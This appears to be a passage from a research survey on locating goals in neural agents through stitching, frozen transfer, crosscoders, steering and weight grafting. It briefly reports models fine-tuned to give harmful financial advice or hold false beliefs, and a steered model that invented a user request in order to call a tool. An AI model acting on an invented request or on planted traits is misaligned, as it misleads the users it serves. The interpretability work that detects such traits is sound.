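Only the "slow" task changes the reward. In the ordinary game, the agent earns small rewards for passing checkpoints, gets a small penalty on all other steps, and loses 100 points if it leaves the course. The slow task removes the small penalty, subtracts 100 points if the speed exceeds 35, and allows 3,000 steps instead of 1,000. Both agents still have to get round the track, so the change is much closer to adding a rule about how to drive than to changing the destination. The scrambled and no-idle tasks change only which actions are available or what they are called.

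The slow result is still informative, because a controller needs the car's speed to keep to a speed limit, and the encoder of an agent without a limit evidently supplied it in a usable form. This isn't very surprising, since any agent needs to estimate its speed to take a corner.

SAPS kept about 77% of the original score on the slow task, compared with 99% when only the seed changed. The difference in reward may explain some of that gap, but the standard deviation of 287 suggests that some stitched agents drove well and others badly. With an encoder from the red-grass game, the slow controller averaged 824 ± 192. R3L's score of 268 is harder to interpret because much of the weakness existed before stitching. Even a complete R3L agent, with its own encoder and controller, averaged only 624 on the slow task.

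The position of the cut also made stitching more likely to succeed. Ricciardi and colleagues treated only the convolutional layers, which process the image, as the encoder, and all later layers as the controller. Their results therefore suggest that early visual features are interchangeable, but deeper layers could still depend heavily on the reward.

SAPS did much worse in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform. Complete agents averaged 221 points on a white background. When Ricciardi and colleagues stitched together agents that differed only in their seed, the average fell to 19 ± 56. They also changed the gravity, which is part of the environment, not the reward. Stitching encoders trained under the usual gravity of −10 to controllers trained under a gravity of −3 gave averages of −242 and −204, little better than the −276 and −271 without a map.

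They suggest that small errors matter more in LunarLander because a slight misalignment can send the craft off course and crash it, while a car that drifts can recover. The similarity scores fit this explanation. After alignment, matched observations had average cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.99 across the two games, so nearly identical representations were not enough for a safe landing. R3L had a similar problem in the Atari game Pong, where complete agents scored 20 or 21 out of 21 but stitched ones averaged between −7 and 8. Here, too, the agents had the same reward and differed only in seed or background colour.

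A failed stitch between a blue and a purple agent would mean little unless stitches between two purple agents succeeded. A successful stitch would also be hard to interpret.

### How unrelated networks can fit together

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that networks with completely different information can pass a common version of the test. In this version, researchers keep both halves fixed and train the map on the task itself until the stitched network gives the right answers, rather than fitting the map to anchors.

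Smith and colleagues began with pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise the digit whatever the background, and another to recognise the colour whatever the digit. They then trained a map between the two networks on pictures where each digit always had its own colour. When they joined the first part of the colour network to the second part of the digit network, the combined network did better than the digit network alone at every layer they tried.

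The colour network might have passed along some information about the digits' shapes, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits from its input. They used an encoder trained only on plain patches of colour and a second half trained only on grey digits, then trained and tested the map on plain patches. The stitched network identified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

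Next they dropped the encoder. For each class, they picked a random list of numbers, made thousands of noisy copies of it, and fed these to the map as if they were activations. This also worked on the digit network. On a network that classifies photographs, it failed at the first two positions, where accuracy was below 5%, but accuracy reached 96.6% at the third position and 100% at the next three. The network's accuracy on real photographs was 76.1%.

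An affine map can do this because it only has to move clusters. Suppose the activations for class $i$ lie close to an average $\mu_i$, and $t_i$ is any set of activations that the second half would label as class $i$. The map needs to satisfy

$$R\mu_i + b = t_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

With ten classes in general position, nine dimensions are enough for a solution, whatever the clusters and targets are. So the map can send "red" to where the second half normally receives a zero and "green" to where it normally receives a one. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added more noise and the clusters began to overlap, which is consistent with this explanation.

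In another experiment that is particularly relevant to goals, they cut a digit network in two and trained a map between the halves to shift every answer by one, so that a picture of a 7 came out as "8". This worked well, especially at later layers. In the same way, a researcher could cut the purple agent in two and train a map between its halves until the agent fetched blue keys, provided its encoder kept track of them. Neither half would have changed, so the new goal would be in the map.

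If the researcher trains the map on the reward for purple keys, the map may learn to compute the right move itself and use the purple controller only to output it. This is easy in a gridworld, where the agent chooses among only a few moves. The result would then show that the blue encoder contains enough information to find purple keys, but not that the purple controller normally reads that information in a similar form.

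### Matching activations, and what each network ignores

One remedy is to fit the map without using the task. Balogh and Jelasity, who made much the same criticism as Smith and colleagues, recommended direct matching, in which the map has to reproduce the second network's own activations on the same inputs. SAPS does essentially this with its anchors.

In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity compared maps fitted by direct matching with maps trained on the task, using ten copies of the ResNet-18 image classifier. The easiest test was whether each layer was rated more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. Direct matching passed every time, but task training passed only 63.75% of the time. Across separately trained copies, direct matching identified the corresponding layer in 66% of cases and task training in 35%. Neither did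 much better than chance on small vision transformers.

They traced the trouble to activations that the second network would never normally receive. For example, a map trained on the task could connect a network's eighth block to the input of its second block with no loss of accuracy, but a detector could perfectly distinguish the resulting activations from the ordinary ones. A researcher can run the same check on a stitched agent. If its controller receives activations unlike any that the purple agent's own encoder produces, its behaviour is weak evidence of how the purple agent works.

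Even direct matching can make two networks seem similar when they rely on different clues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tested it on two networks trained on the same pictures. For the first network, each training picture also contained a coloured pixel that indicated its class, and without the pixels this network did little better than guessing. The second network was trained without the pixels. On pictures that contained both kinds of clue, direct matching made the two networks seem highly similar in the deeper layers.

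This happened because the clues were correlated. If the pixel is red whenever the picture shows a cat, a map can turn "red pixel" into "cat" and reproduce the second network's activations fairly well. The same could happen with the keys. If the blue and purple keys are usually in the same room, a map can estimate the purple key's location from the blue key's, and the blue encoder will seem to track both.

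Athanasiadis and colleagues addressed this by testing what each network ignores. For each real picture, they started with random noise and adjusted it until the first network represented it almost exactly as it represented the picture. They then fitted the map on these artificial inputs and tested the stitched network on real ones. If the second network ignores the same things as the first, it should respond to the artificial input much as it does to the real picture, so the map can learn the right correspondence. Otherwise, the map has to match activations that have little to do with the picture.

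They tried this with four first networks and measured how closely each stitched network's predictions agreed with those of the second network:

1. the second network itself;
2. a copy from a different random seed;
3. a network that had first learned from unlabelled pictures;
4. the network with the pixel shortcut.

Under the new test, agreement fell more steeply with each step down this list, and it soon reached chance for the shortcut network. The test also mostly stopped the map from using pixel clues that neither network had seen in training. However, the map has to be trained to match the second network's responses, because training it on the correct labels removed the benefit.

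With this test, Athanasiadis and colleagues also found differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to a picture. The two had seemed similar under the usual stitching method. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and the researchers can't tell which version of the test is most accurate because there is no independent measure of how similar two networks are.

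In the gridworld, a researcher could look for pairs of boards that the blue encoder represents almost identically. If two such boards differ only in where the purple key is, the purple agent will go different ways on them, but no map from the blue encoder can give the purple controller the information it needs to do so. Finding such pairs would be good evidence that the blue encoder discards the purple key's position, but not that it contains the blue agent's goal.

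### Freezing the encoder and training a new controller

Frozen transfer avoids having to match two networks. The researcher keeps the blue agent's encoder fixed, attaches a new controller with random weights, and trains only the controller to fetch purple keys. This is a more lenient test than stitching because the new controller can adapt to whatever form the encoder's information takes.

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a large experiment of this kind. The agent saw a maze as a 15×15-pixel image and earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. The image showed the agent's position but not the goal's, so the network had to store the goal's location in its weights. Moving the goal changed which square both gave the reward and ended the episode, but the walls, moves and images stayed the same.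 This is much closer to changing only the goal than anything in the racing experiments.

Each agent first learned to reach one square, using DQN. Wang and colleagues froze its encoder as soon as the agent had finished 100 episodes in a row within the 100-step limit. They then gave a new controller 100,000 steps to learn each of the 173 possible goals, including the original one. With 30 agent designs and five runs of each, they had 150 encoders and 25,950 combinations of encoder and goal.

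The main baseline was an agent that learned each new goal from scratch, with no frozen parts. If the frozen encoder is useful, its controller should learn faster than this agent. There were two other baselines: one used a frozen encoder with random weights, and the other had no encoder.

In many designs, the encoder also learned an auxiliary task during its original training, which was an extra prediction such as the agent's coordinates, its next state, or the values of five imaginary goals at the corners and centre of the maze. The designs also differed in the activation function, the operation that each unit of the encoder's last layer applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The alternative, FTA, sorts each number into one of 20 bins and gives each bin its own output, so most outputs are zero.

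#### When a frozen encoder slows learning down

The ReLU encoders with no auxiliary task produced negative transfer on average, meaning that new controllers learned more slowly with them than agents did from scratch. The effect depended strongly on the distance between the new goal and the original one. Wang and colleagues ranked the goals by how easily an agent could get from one to another, so two squares on opposite sides of a wall could count as far apart. Many ReLU encoders were very good for nearby goals, but for distant goals they were much worse than starting from scratch and nearly as bad as having no encoder.

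A likely explanation is that these encoders had specialised in the original goal. Suppose an encoder keeps only each square's distance from that goal and the direction to move from that square. If the new goal is near the original, the best move stays the same on most squares, so that information remains useful. If the new goal is across the maze, the best move changes on many squares, and the new controller may have to distinguish squares that the encoder represents identically.

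Wang and colleagues measured specialisation with a score they call diversity. For two squares $i$ and $j$, let $d_v$ be the difference in their estimated values and $d_s$ the distance between their representations, each divided by its maximum. Over $N$ sampled states,

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\min\!\left(\frac{d_v(i,j)}{d_s(i,j)+0.01},\,1\right).$$

If the distances between representations only reflect differences in value, most of the fractions are close to 1 and diversity is close to 0. Diversity rises when the encoder also separates squares that are equally valuable. Among the ReLU encoders, those with low diversity transferred worse. Every FTA encoder had higher diversity than every ReLU encoder, although the best FTA encoders had some of the lowest diversity in their group.

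Nearly all the FTA encoders, with or without an auxiliary task, beat learning from scratch, and they did almost as well on distant goals as on near ones. FTA's larger number of features (640, against 32 for the standard ReLU encoder) doesn't explain this, because ReLU encoders with 640 features still did poorly on distant goals. So two agents with the same reward, maze and learning algorithm can give opposite results because of one design choice, and poor transfer need not come from a difference in goals. The Atari agents of Halvagal and colleagues also show this, because their transfer depended on the learning algorithm.

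Estimating the values of the five imaginary goals helped ReLU encoders more than any other auxiliary task. This agrees with Park's finding that extra tasks lead networks to form more similar representations of the same world. But no auxiliary task made ReLU encoders transfer well to the least similar goals.

#### Why a linear controller was not enough

The controllers in these results were small neural networks with two hidden layers. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with linear ones, which estimate the value of each move as a weighted sum of the encoder's features, no frozen encoder beat learning from scratch, even when it had been trained with FTA or an auxiliary task.

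This can happen even when the encoder has lost no information. Suppose the encoder's only feature is the value of each square in a corridor for an agent whose goal is at the right-hand end, so the feature rises steadily from left to right. If the goal moves to the middle, the correct values rise as far as the middle and then fall. Multiplying the old feature by a number and adding a constant can't produce that pattern. But the feature is different on every square, so a non-linear controller can use it to work out where the agent is and assign the right value.

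An agent that learns from scratch doesn't have this difficulty, because its encoder can develop features that suit the new goal. The failure of linear controllers therefore shows that the features were still shaped for the old goal, or at least weren't directly usable for new ones. In the linear boats, a single shared estimate worked for every cost and only the weights had to change, but in this maze the part that Wang and colleagues had labelled the encoder contained reward-specific structure, some of which the new controller had to undo.

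They also tried frozen transfer on three Atari games, moving Rainbow, a stronger agent, from each game's default mode to other modes. Using its frozen encoder generally beat learning from scratch, while agents with a frozen random encoder generally learned hardly anything. But the modes change things like the speed and type of traffic, so these results concern changes in the environment more than changes of goal.

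### What each outcome implies about location

Stitching and frozen transfer are most useful together because they require different things of the encoder. This table applies when the researcher has fitted the stitching map to matched boards without using the reward, and both tests work between agents with the same reward.

| | A new controller learns to fetch purple keys | A new controller fails to learn |
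|---|---|---|
| **The purple agent's controller works with the blue encoder** | The encoder carries what both agents need, in a similar form | The new controller's training probably went wrong |
| **The purple agent's controller doesn't work with it** | The information is there, but in a form that the map can't convert accurately enough | The encoder has probably lost or obscured something that the purple agent needs |

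If both tests succeed, the layers after the cut can supply whatever makes an agent fetch purple keys. The blue encoder may still contain the blue agent's goal. For example, it might have a feature for "distance to the nearest blue key" alongside a complete map of the board, and a purple controller could ignore that feature. To check for this, a researcher could count how often the stitched agent fetches a blue key by mistake. If two purple agents stitched together do so on 3% of boards, and a blue encoder with a purple controller does so on 20%, something in the blue encoder is biasing the agent towards blue keys.

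If both tests fail, the reward has probably affected the encoder, but perhaps only by changing which facts it keeps. An encoder that has lost the purple key's position would fail both tests, even if the blue agent's preference for blue keys were entirely in its controller. To help separate these possibilities, the researcher could give the new controller the purple key's position as an extra input and train it again. If it now learns as fast as it does with a purple agent's encoder, the missing fact explains most of the failure.

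The researcher can then repeat the tests with the cut at different layers. Suppose the blue encoder works as well as a purple one with the cut after the third layer but much worse with the cut after the fourth. The fourth layer would then be a sensible place to look for structure that depends on the reward. That structure could be a goal, or just a fact that the blue agent had no reason to keep.

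## Extracting the difference and testing it by intervention

Stitching and frozen transfer can narrow the search to a layer, but that layer may still contain hundreds of features that differ between the agents. To isolate these features, researchers have to compare the networks feature by feature or weight by weight. This is difficult for networks trained separately, because their neurons don't correspond. A common solution is to fine-tune two copies of one network on different rewards.

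### Fine-tuning two copies of one network

Both agents start from a common network with weights $\theta_0$. Fine-tuning one copy on blue keys gives weights $\theta_0+\delta_b$, and fine-tuning the other on purple keys gives $\theta_0+\delta_p$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $\delta_b-\delta_p$, because $\theta_0$ cancels, along with everything that set the common network apart from networks with other seeds. A given neuron usually keeps much the same role in both copies, so researchers can subtract weights or activations directly instead of fitting a map between the two networks.

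Fine-tuning is itself random, so some of the seed problem remains. A researcher can measure how much by fine-tuning several copies on blue keys with different seeds and comparing them with each other.

In exchange, the researcher gives up evidence of convergence. If two agents trained from scratch both represent the walls, each must have learned to do so, whereas two copies of one network may both do so only because they inherited the representation and further training didn't remove it.

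Like the agents that Brown and Young trained on two targets in turn, the copies also inherit goals. If the common network learned to fetch keys of any colour, both copies will probably still do so to some extent, and subtraction will cancel that goal.

Old preferences can also weaken new ones. When the second target shared a feature with the first, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second target's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. The blue and purple copies might therefore rely on their old attraction to keys and develop only a slight preference for one colour. Starting both copies from a network that had learned to explore rooms, with no reward for keys, would avoid this problem, though that network would have goals of its own.

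### Why overall similarity misses the change

Reinforcement learning can change what a network does even when the overall similarity score between the versions before and after training stays close to 1. *PRISM* describes three language models before and after training that rewarded correct answers in subjects such as maths and coding. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same 200 texts and computed a similarity score called CKA at every layer. It stayed above 0.998 for all three models on all three kinds of text.

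| Model | Maths problems solved before | After | Lowest CKA at any layer, on maths text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 75.5% | 79.5% | 0.9997 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 43.1% | 64.6% | 0.9996 |
| Nemotron-H | 61.6% | 83.0% | 0.9993 |

The reward changed these models' skill, but nobody tested whether it changed their goals. If CKA hardly reflects a rise in performance from 43% to 65%, it could easily miss a new goal too, especially one in a low-variance feature. The researchers also averaged each text's activations over all its tokens, which would dilute a change confined to a few of them. So a CKA near 1 between two copies of one network is almost no evidence that their goals match.

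Comparing weights raises a different problem, because which weights change most may depend more on the training method than on what the network learns. Reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of the weights by more than 1%, which could narrow the search. But when the researchers skipped an earlier training stage, reinforcement learning changed each type of weight in nearly the same proportions, even though it improved the models far less.

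### Sorting features with a crosscoder

A crosscoder describes two networks' activations with a single list of features. The list can be much longer than the number of neurons, but only a few features are active on any one input. The researcher runs networks $A$ and $B$ on the same input $x$, and an encoder combines their activations into one strength $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$. Two separate decoders then reconstruct each network's activations from those strengths:

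$$\hat h^A(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A+b^A,\qquad \hat h^B(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B+b^B.$$

The vector $d_j^A$ is what feature $j$ contributes to network $A$ when its strength is 1, and $b^A$ is a constant. If network $A$ does not use feature $j$, $d_j^A$ should be close to zero.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used this to sort features with the relative decoder norm,

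$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert-\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A\rVert,\lVert d_j^B\rVert)}\right).$$

A feature counted as exclusive to $A$ if its score was below 0.1, exclusive to $B$ if it was above 0.9, and shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a feature whose decoder vector has length 0.1 in $A$ and 1 in $B$ scores 0.95, so it counts as exclusive to $B$.

For the two key-fetching copies, the crosscoder would ideally find shared features for walls and the ball, and a few exclusive features related to the goal. But a feature that the crosscoder treats as exclusive may exist in both agents. Suppose both copies have the same feature for "target ahead", which is active for blue keys in one and for purple keys in the other. A single strength $f_j(x)$ can't match both patterns, so the crosscoder would need two features, each exclusive to one copy. Minder and colleagues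 acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that has become active in new situations. To check for this, a researcher could look for pairs of exclusive features whose decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction.

### False exclusive features

Crosscoders can also label a feature exclusive when both networks use it in the same situations. Minder and colleagues studied two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model: the base version, which only continues text, and the chat version, fine-tuned for conversation. The first crosscoders kept the number of active features low with an L1 penalty, which adds

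$$\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert\big)$$

to the training loss. This penalty leads to two kinds of error.

In the first, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, a feature contributes less to the base model than to the chat model. Setting its base decoder vector to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, so the feature appears exclusive to the chat model.

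The second error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared feature as two features, each exclusive to one model. If the shared feature has strength 3 and a decoder vector of length 1 in both models, the penalty is $3\times(1+1)=6$ for one shared feature and $3+3=6$ for two exclusive ones, so it does not favour the correct description.

Minder and colleagues developed a test for both errors, called latent scaling. They took a feature's contribution to the chat model and found the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

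$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2.$$

They then found the best multiple for the chat model in the same way. If the ratio of the base model's multiple to the chat model's is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, the base model has the feature just as strongly. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed a version of this test.

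The remedy was BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across each batch of inputs. Training no longer pushes small decoder vectors to zero, and a feature split in two counts as two toward the limit instead of one. Most of the exclusive features that the BatchTopK crosscoder found passed the test.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to its middle layer, added the contributions of selected chat features, and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. They measured the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the ordinary chat model. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With the L1 penalty, the relative norm did not indicate which features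 mattered.

All the features together closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses. The part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the features did, so a goal could be missing from the features entirely.

### Features that a crosscoder misses

A standard crosscoder is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both networks reduces the training loss twice. To correct this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, proposed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some features for each network and fixes their decoder vectors in the other network at zero.

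Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the method on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one network. It found more of these 102 than the standard version did, especially when the list of features was shorter than the list of concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled as exclusive. They consider this a worthwhile trade-off for a safety audit, since later tests can eliminate false positives.

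They then compared Llama and Qwen, two separately trained families of language models. Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. One exception was a Qwen feature that controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still contain information about those positions, because "exclusive" refers only to how a network represents something. Similarly, an exclusive blue-key feature in the blue agent would not show that the purple agent can't locate blue keys.

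In preliminary experiments, their method had trouble with a base model and its fine-tuned copy, which is the arrangement that removes most of the seed problem. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain why such pairs are difficult. Narrow fine-tuning changes so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without representing the change at all. Their version adds a term to the loss that concerns only the difference between the models:

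$$\Big\lVert\big(h^B-h^A\big)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,\big(d_j^B-d_j^A\big)\Big\rVert^2.$$

The set $N$ contains the 80% of features that aren't reserved for shared structure, so the shared features can't absorb the difference. The crosscoder is also trained partly on responses written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten language models, each fine-tuned to have a particular trait, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give harmful financial advice. They chose the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature's decoder vector to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In all ten models, they found a feature that affected the trait. None of the older crosscoders in their comparison yielded such a feature in more than six.

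The same steering also produced the harmful advice and the false beliefs in the original model, so fine-tuning may have made the model use an existing direction more readily instead of creating a new one. That would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to retarget a network, but it also means that an exclusive feature is not necessarily new.

The trait most like a goal was a preference for cats, which one model had acquired from training on sequences of numbers. When the researchers subtracted the feature and asked this model for its favourite animal, it said it had none. When they added the feature to the original model, it expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. So the feature helped sustain the preference but didn't determine which animal the model preferred. In the gridworld, the equivalent would be a feature that makes an agent fetch keys but doesn't determine their colour.

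To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This is reassuring, but a harder test would compare two copies fine-tuned on the same reward with different seeds. Those copies would differ slightly, and a method designed to amplify small differences might find features there too.

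### One feature that triggers tool use

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a copy trained by reinforcement learning to call tools (external functions, such as one that splits a list). Steering a single feature exclusive to the trained copy raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 48 to 82). The best result with a standard crosscoder was an increase of 70 points, but it required steering 33 features.

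The feature appears to represent a format, as it is active on the markers and standard phrases that surround tool calls. In one example, the prompt listed some tools but contained no clear request, and the unsteered model asked what the user wanted. The steered model invented a request to split a list of five numbers and then called a tool to fulfil it. An agent whose goal was to help the user would have had no reason to do this. Similarly, Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the exclusive features in their chat model were active mainly on the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

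The exclusive features also did not contain the whole difference. Steering 38 shared features raised correct tool calls by 62.5 points. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the original model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, that model went from never naming a correct tool to naming one on 6.8% of prompts, averaged over 48 crosscoders. Part of what reinforcement learning had added was therefore in the features labelled as shared, which a researcher following the subtraction strategy would have discarded.

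Reconstruction alone also raised the trained model's rate from 19% to 50%, so anyone who intervenes through a crosscoder should measure the effect of reconstruction separately. The steering results come from 40 prompts per setting, and Shportko and colleagues did not retest the best settings on new prompts.

### Grafting weights in Craftax

*Searching for Goals* describes attempts to redirect the Craftax agent by changing first its activations and then its weights. The agent was a transformer with about five million weights, trained with PPO for a billion steps. Its ordinary reward came from completing increasingly difficult achievements, which required gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The author hoped that such a varied game would encourage the agent to develop long-range reasoning that could serve different goals.

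The first attempt used the goal probes mentioned earlier. They did no better than probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals either.

The second approach was to look for goals in the weights:

1. Fine-tune the agent for another 50 million steps on a new reward, for example one given only for killing cows. Penalise changes to the weights during this stage.
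2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy only the most-changed weights into the original agent, and leave all its other weights alone.
4. Measure how much of the new reward the resulting agent earns over 1,000 episodes.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, from the fine-tuned agent into the original was enough for the original to do as well as the fine-tuned agent on the new objective. Copying 50,000 weights produced agents that crafted torches, built bridges across water or killed cows.

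These weights may evaluate actions with respect to a goal, in which case grafting them makes the agent value cow-killing more. The author thinks it more likely that they strengthen an immediate association between a situation and an action, such as mining coal when it is nearby. On this reading, fine-tuning on coal strengthens a reflex the agent already had and doesn't involve planning.

The author also found no common set of weights that could direct the agent towards arbitrary goals, only sets that seemed tied to particular ones. The agent could be made to pursue things it had learned to do in training, but the method offers no obvious way to give it an arbitrary new goal. This is much closer to what Wentworth's critics expected than to a general search process with a replaceable target.

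The small size of the grafts is less surprising than it looks. Copying all the changed weights is bound to work, since it reproduces the fine-tuned agent, and the penalty in the first step discouraged large changes. Most of the new rewards were also for things the original agent already did in ordinary play. Because the author measured only the new reward, an agent that killed more cows while pursuing all its old aims would have scored well. A useful control would be to fine-tune a copy on the ordinary reward for another 50 million steps, graft its most-changed weights in the same way, and check that the agent doesn't start killing cows.

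### Editing a destination in a maze

Mini and colleagues had more success with activations. Their maze network had 3.5 million weights, and they found the 11 cheese-tracking channels by looking at images of every channel in the layer. Each channel is a 16×16 grid laid over the maze, and these 11 had high activations at the cheese's location.

In the simplest edit, mentioned earlier, the researchers chose a spot in the maze and set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to 5.5. To measure how well this redirected the agent, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent assigned to the moves leading there. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, which was the agent's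 other goal. None of the edits attracted the agent as strongly as real cheese.

Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it had no effect. When they combined the two edits that worked, each still had its effect.

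These interventions may not have changed a goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese, and the edits to channel 55 may have made the agent act as if the cheese were somewhere else. On this reading, the channels hold a world-model feature, the cheese's location, which later layers use as a destination. An agent trained to avoid cheese would need the same feature, so comparing it with the cheese-seeking agent would cancel out these channels, even though they are the best known place to redirect the network.

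### A network with several targets

A later project studied a network that had to pursue several targets in order. In the game Heist, an agent collects a blue key, a green key and a red key, each of which opens a lock, and then takes a gem. The network mostly used the same channels for all four targets, at different levels of activation, rather than a separate set for each. As the agent moved towards a target, a channel's activity rose and fell in nearly the same way regardless of the target, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 in two layers.

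Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed which key the agent fetched. In a maze with four arms, no locks and one target in each arm, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials without this change. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it went to the green key first in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%.

Strongly negative activations probably mark the parts of the maze that the agent has yet to visit. As the agent collects each key, the activations around the key's location rise towards zero. Adding a positive number everywhere therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. To test this explanation, the researchers set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. This happened whichever item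 was in each arm, so the signal seems to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects. The project covered one small network in one game, and the large offsets may push the network into states that it would never reach on its own.

This result shows that the methods described so far can miss a difference between agents. If a blue agent and a purple agent differed only by a constant offset of this kind, the similarity measures would ignore it, as they do all constant shifts. A crosscoder could absorb it into the constants $b^A$ and $b^B$, and no exclusive feature would appear. Researchers should therefore also compare the two agents' average activations, which is easy when both are copies of one network.

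### Alternating between blue and purple keys

The project behind the key example came close to a direct test of the subtraction strategy. In it, one agent trained with PPO on a 4×4 board containing a moving ball, a blue key, a purple key and a third key of some other colour. In a blue phase, the agent earned nearly 1 point for the blue key and 0.1 for either of the others. In a purple phase, the purple key earned the larger reward.

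The phases alternated every 15 rounds of play and training. At first the agent needed much longer than one phase to learn either task. Later it switched within a single phase, and its average reward usually reached between 0.9 and 0.95 by the end. All ten random seeds gave similar results, though performance temporarily collapsed in some. The post describing the project does not report finding where the goal was represented. Its author suspected that the network contained a separate goal representation, and planned to look for it in copies of the network saved at the end of each phase.

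Fast switching suggests that the agent kept most of its skills between phases and had to change only something small, but it doesn't show that this was a goal slot. Suppose the observation has one input for "blue" and another for "purple" at each square. Swapping the weights attached to those two inputs would turn a perfect blue agent into a perfect purple one, with no other change to the network. Training could have produced a change like this, in which case the two agents would differ only in how the first layer weights the colour inputs.

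The saved networks would still be very useful for a comparison. Take three in a row, from a blue phase, the purple phase after it and the next blue phase, with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The quantity

$$w_2-\frac{w_1+w_3}{2}$$

is large for weights that changed in the purple phase and then changed back. If a weight merely drifted by the same amount in each phase, the result is zero. A researcher could average this over many cycles to find weights that consistently follow the reward, then copy them from a purple network into a blue one.

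### What would make a transplant decisive

None of these experiments had all the controls needed to show that a transplanted part contains a goal. For the blue and purple agents, the main transplants and the results to look for would be:

| Transplant | Result if the part holds the goal |
|---|---|
| From a purple agent into a blue one | It fetches purple keys and leaves blue ones |
| From a blue agent into a purple one | It fetches blue keys and leaves purple ones |
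| Between two blue agents, or two purple agents | Nothing changes |
| The same number of other weights, from a purple agent into a blue one | It still fetches blue keys |

The recipient has to pursue the donor's goal on boards that neither agent has seen, with the rooms arranged differently, because otherwise the transplant may have carried over only a few memorised routes. It also has to dodge the ball and get round walls about as well as before. Suppose a blue agent fetches the purple key on 2% of boards before a transplant and on 50% afterwards. This large change could occur if the agent had merely lost its preference and took whichever key was closer. A real change of goal should bring the figure close to the purple donor's own rate.

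Transplants between agents with the same reward show how much damage the procedure itself does. If a blue agent becomes clumsy or indecisive after receiving a part from another blue agent, the same effects after receiving a purple part are not evidence about goals. This control matters even more for agents trained from scratch, because a poor map between the networks could cause a failure by itself, as in stitching.

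An agent might also pass all these tests because the transplant made it mistake one colour for the other. To check for this, a researcher could make colour matter for something besides keys, for example by making blue floor tiles slippery and purple ones safe. An agent with a new goal would fetch purple keys and still avoid the blue tiles. An agent that confuses the two colours would start avoiding the purple tiles instead.

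It is harder to distinguish a goal from a set of reflexes like those in the Craftax agent. One way is to give the recipient a skill that the donor lacks. Before the transplant, the researcher could train the blue agent on boards with sliding doors, which the purple agent has never encountered. A transplanted reflex such as "purple key ahead, step forward" would not get the recipient through a sliding door to a purple key. If the recipient opened the door to get the key, it would be using its own knowledge to reach the donor's goal.
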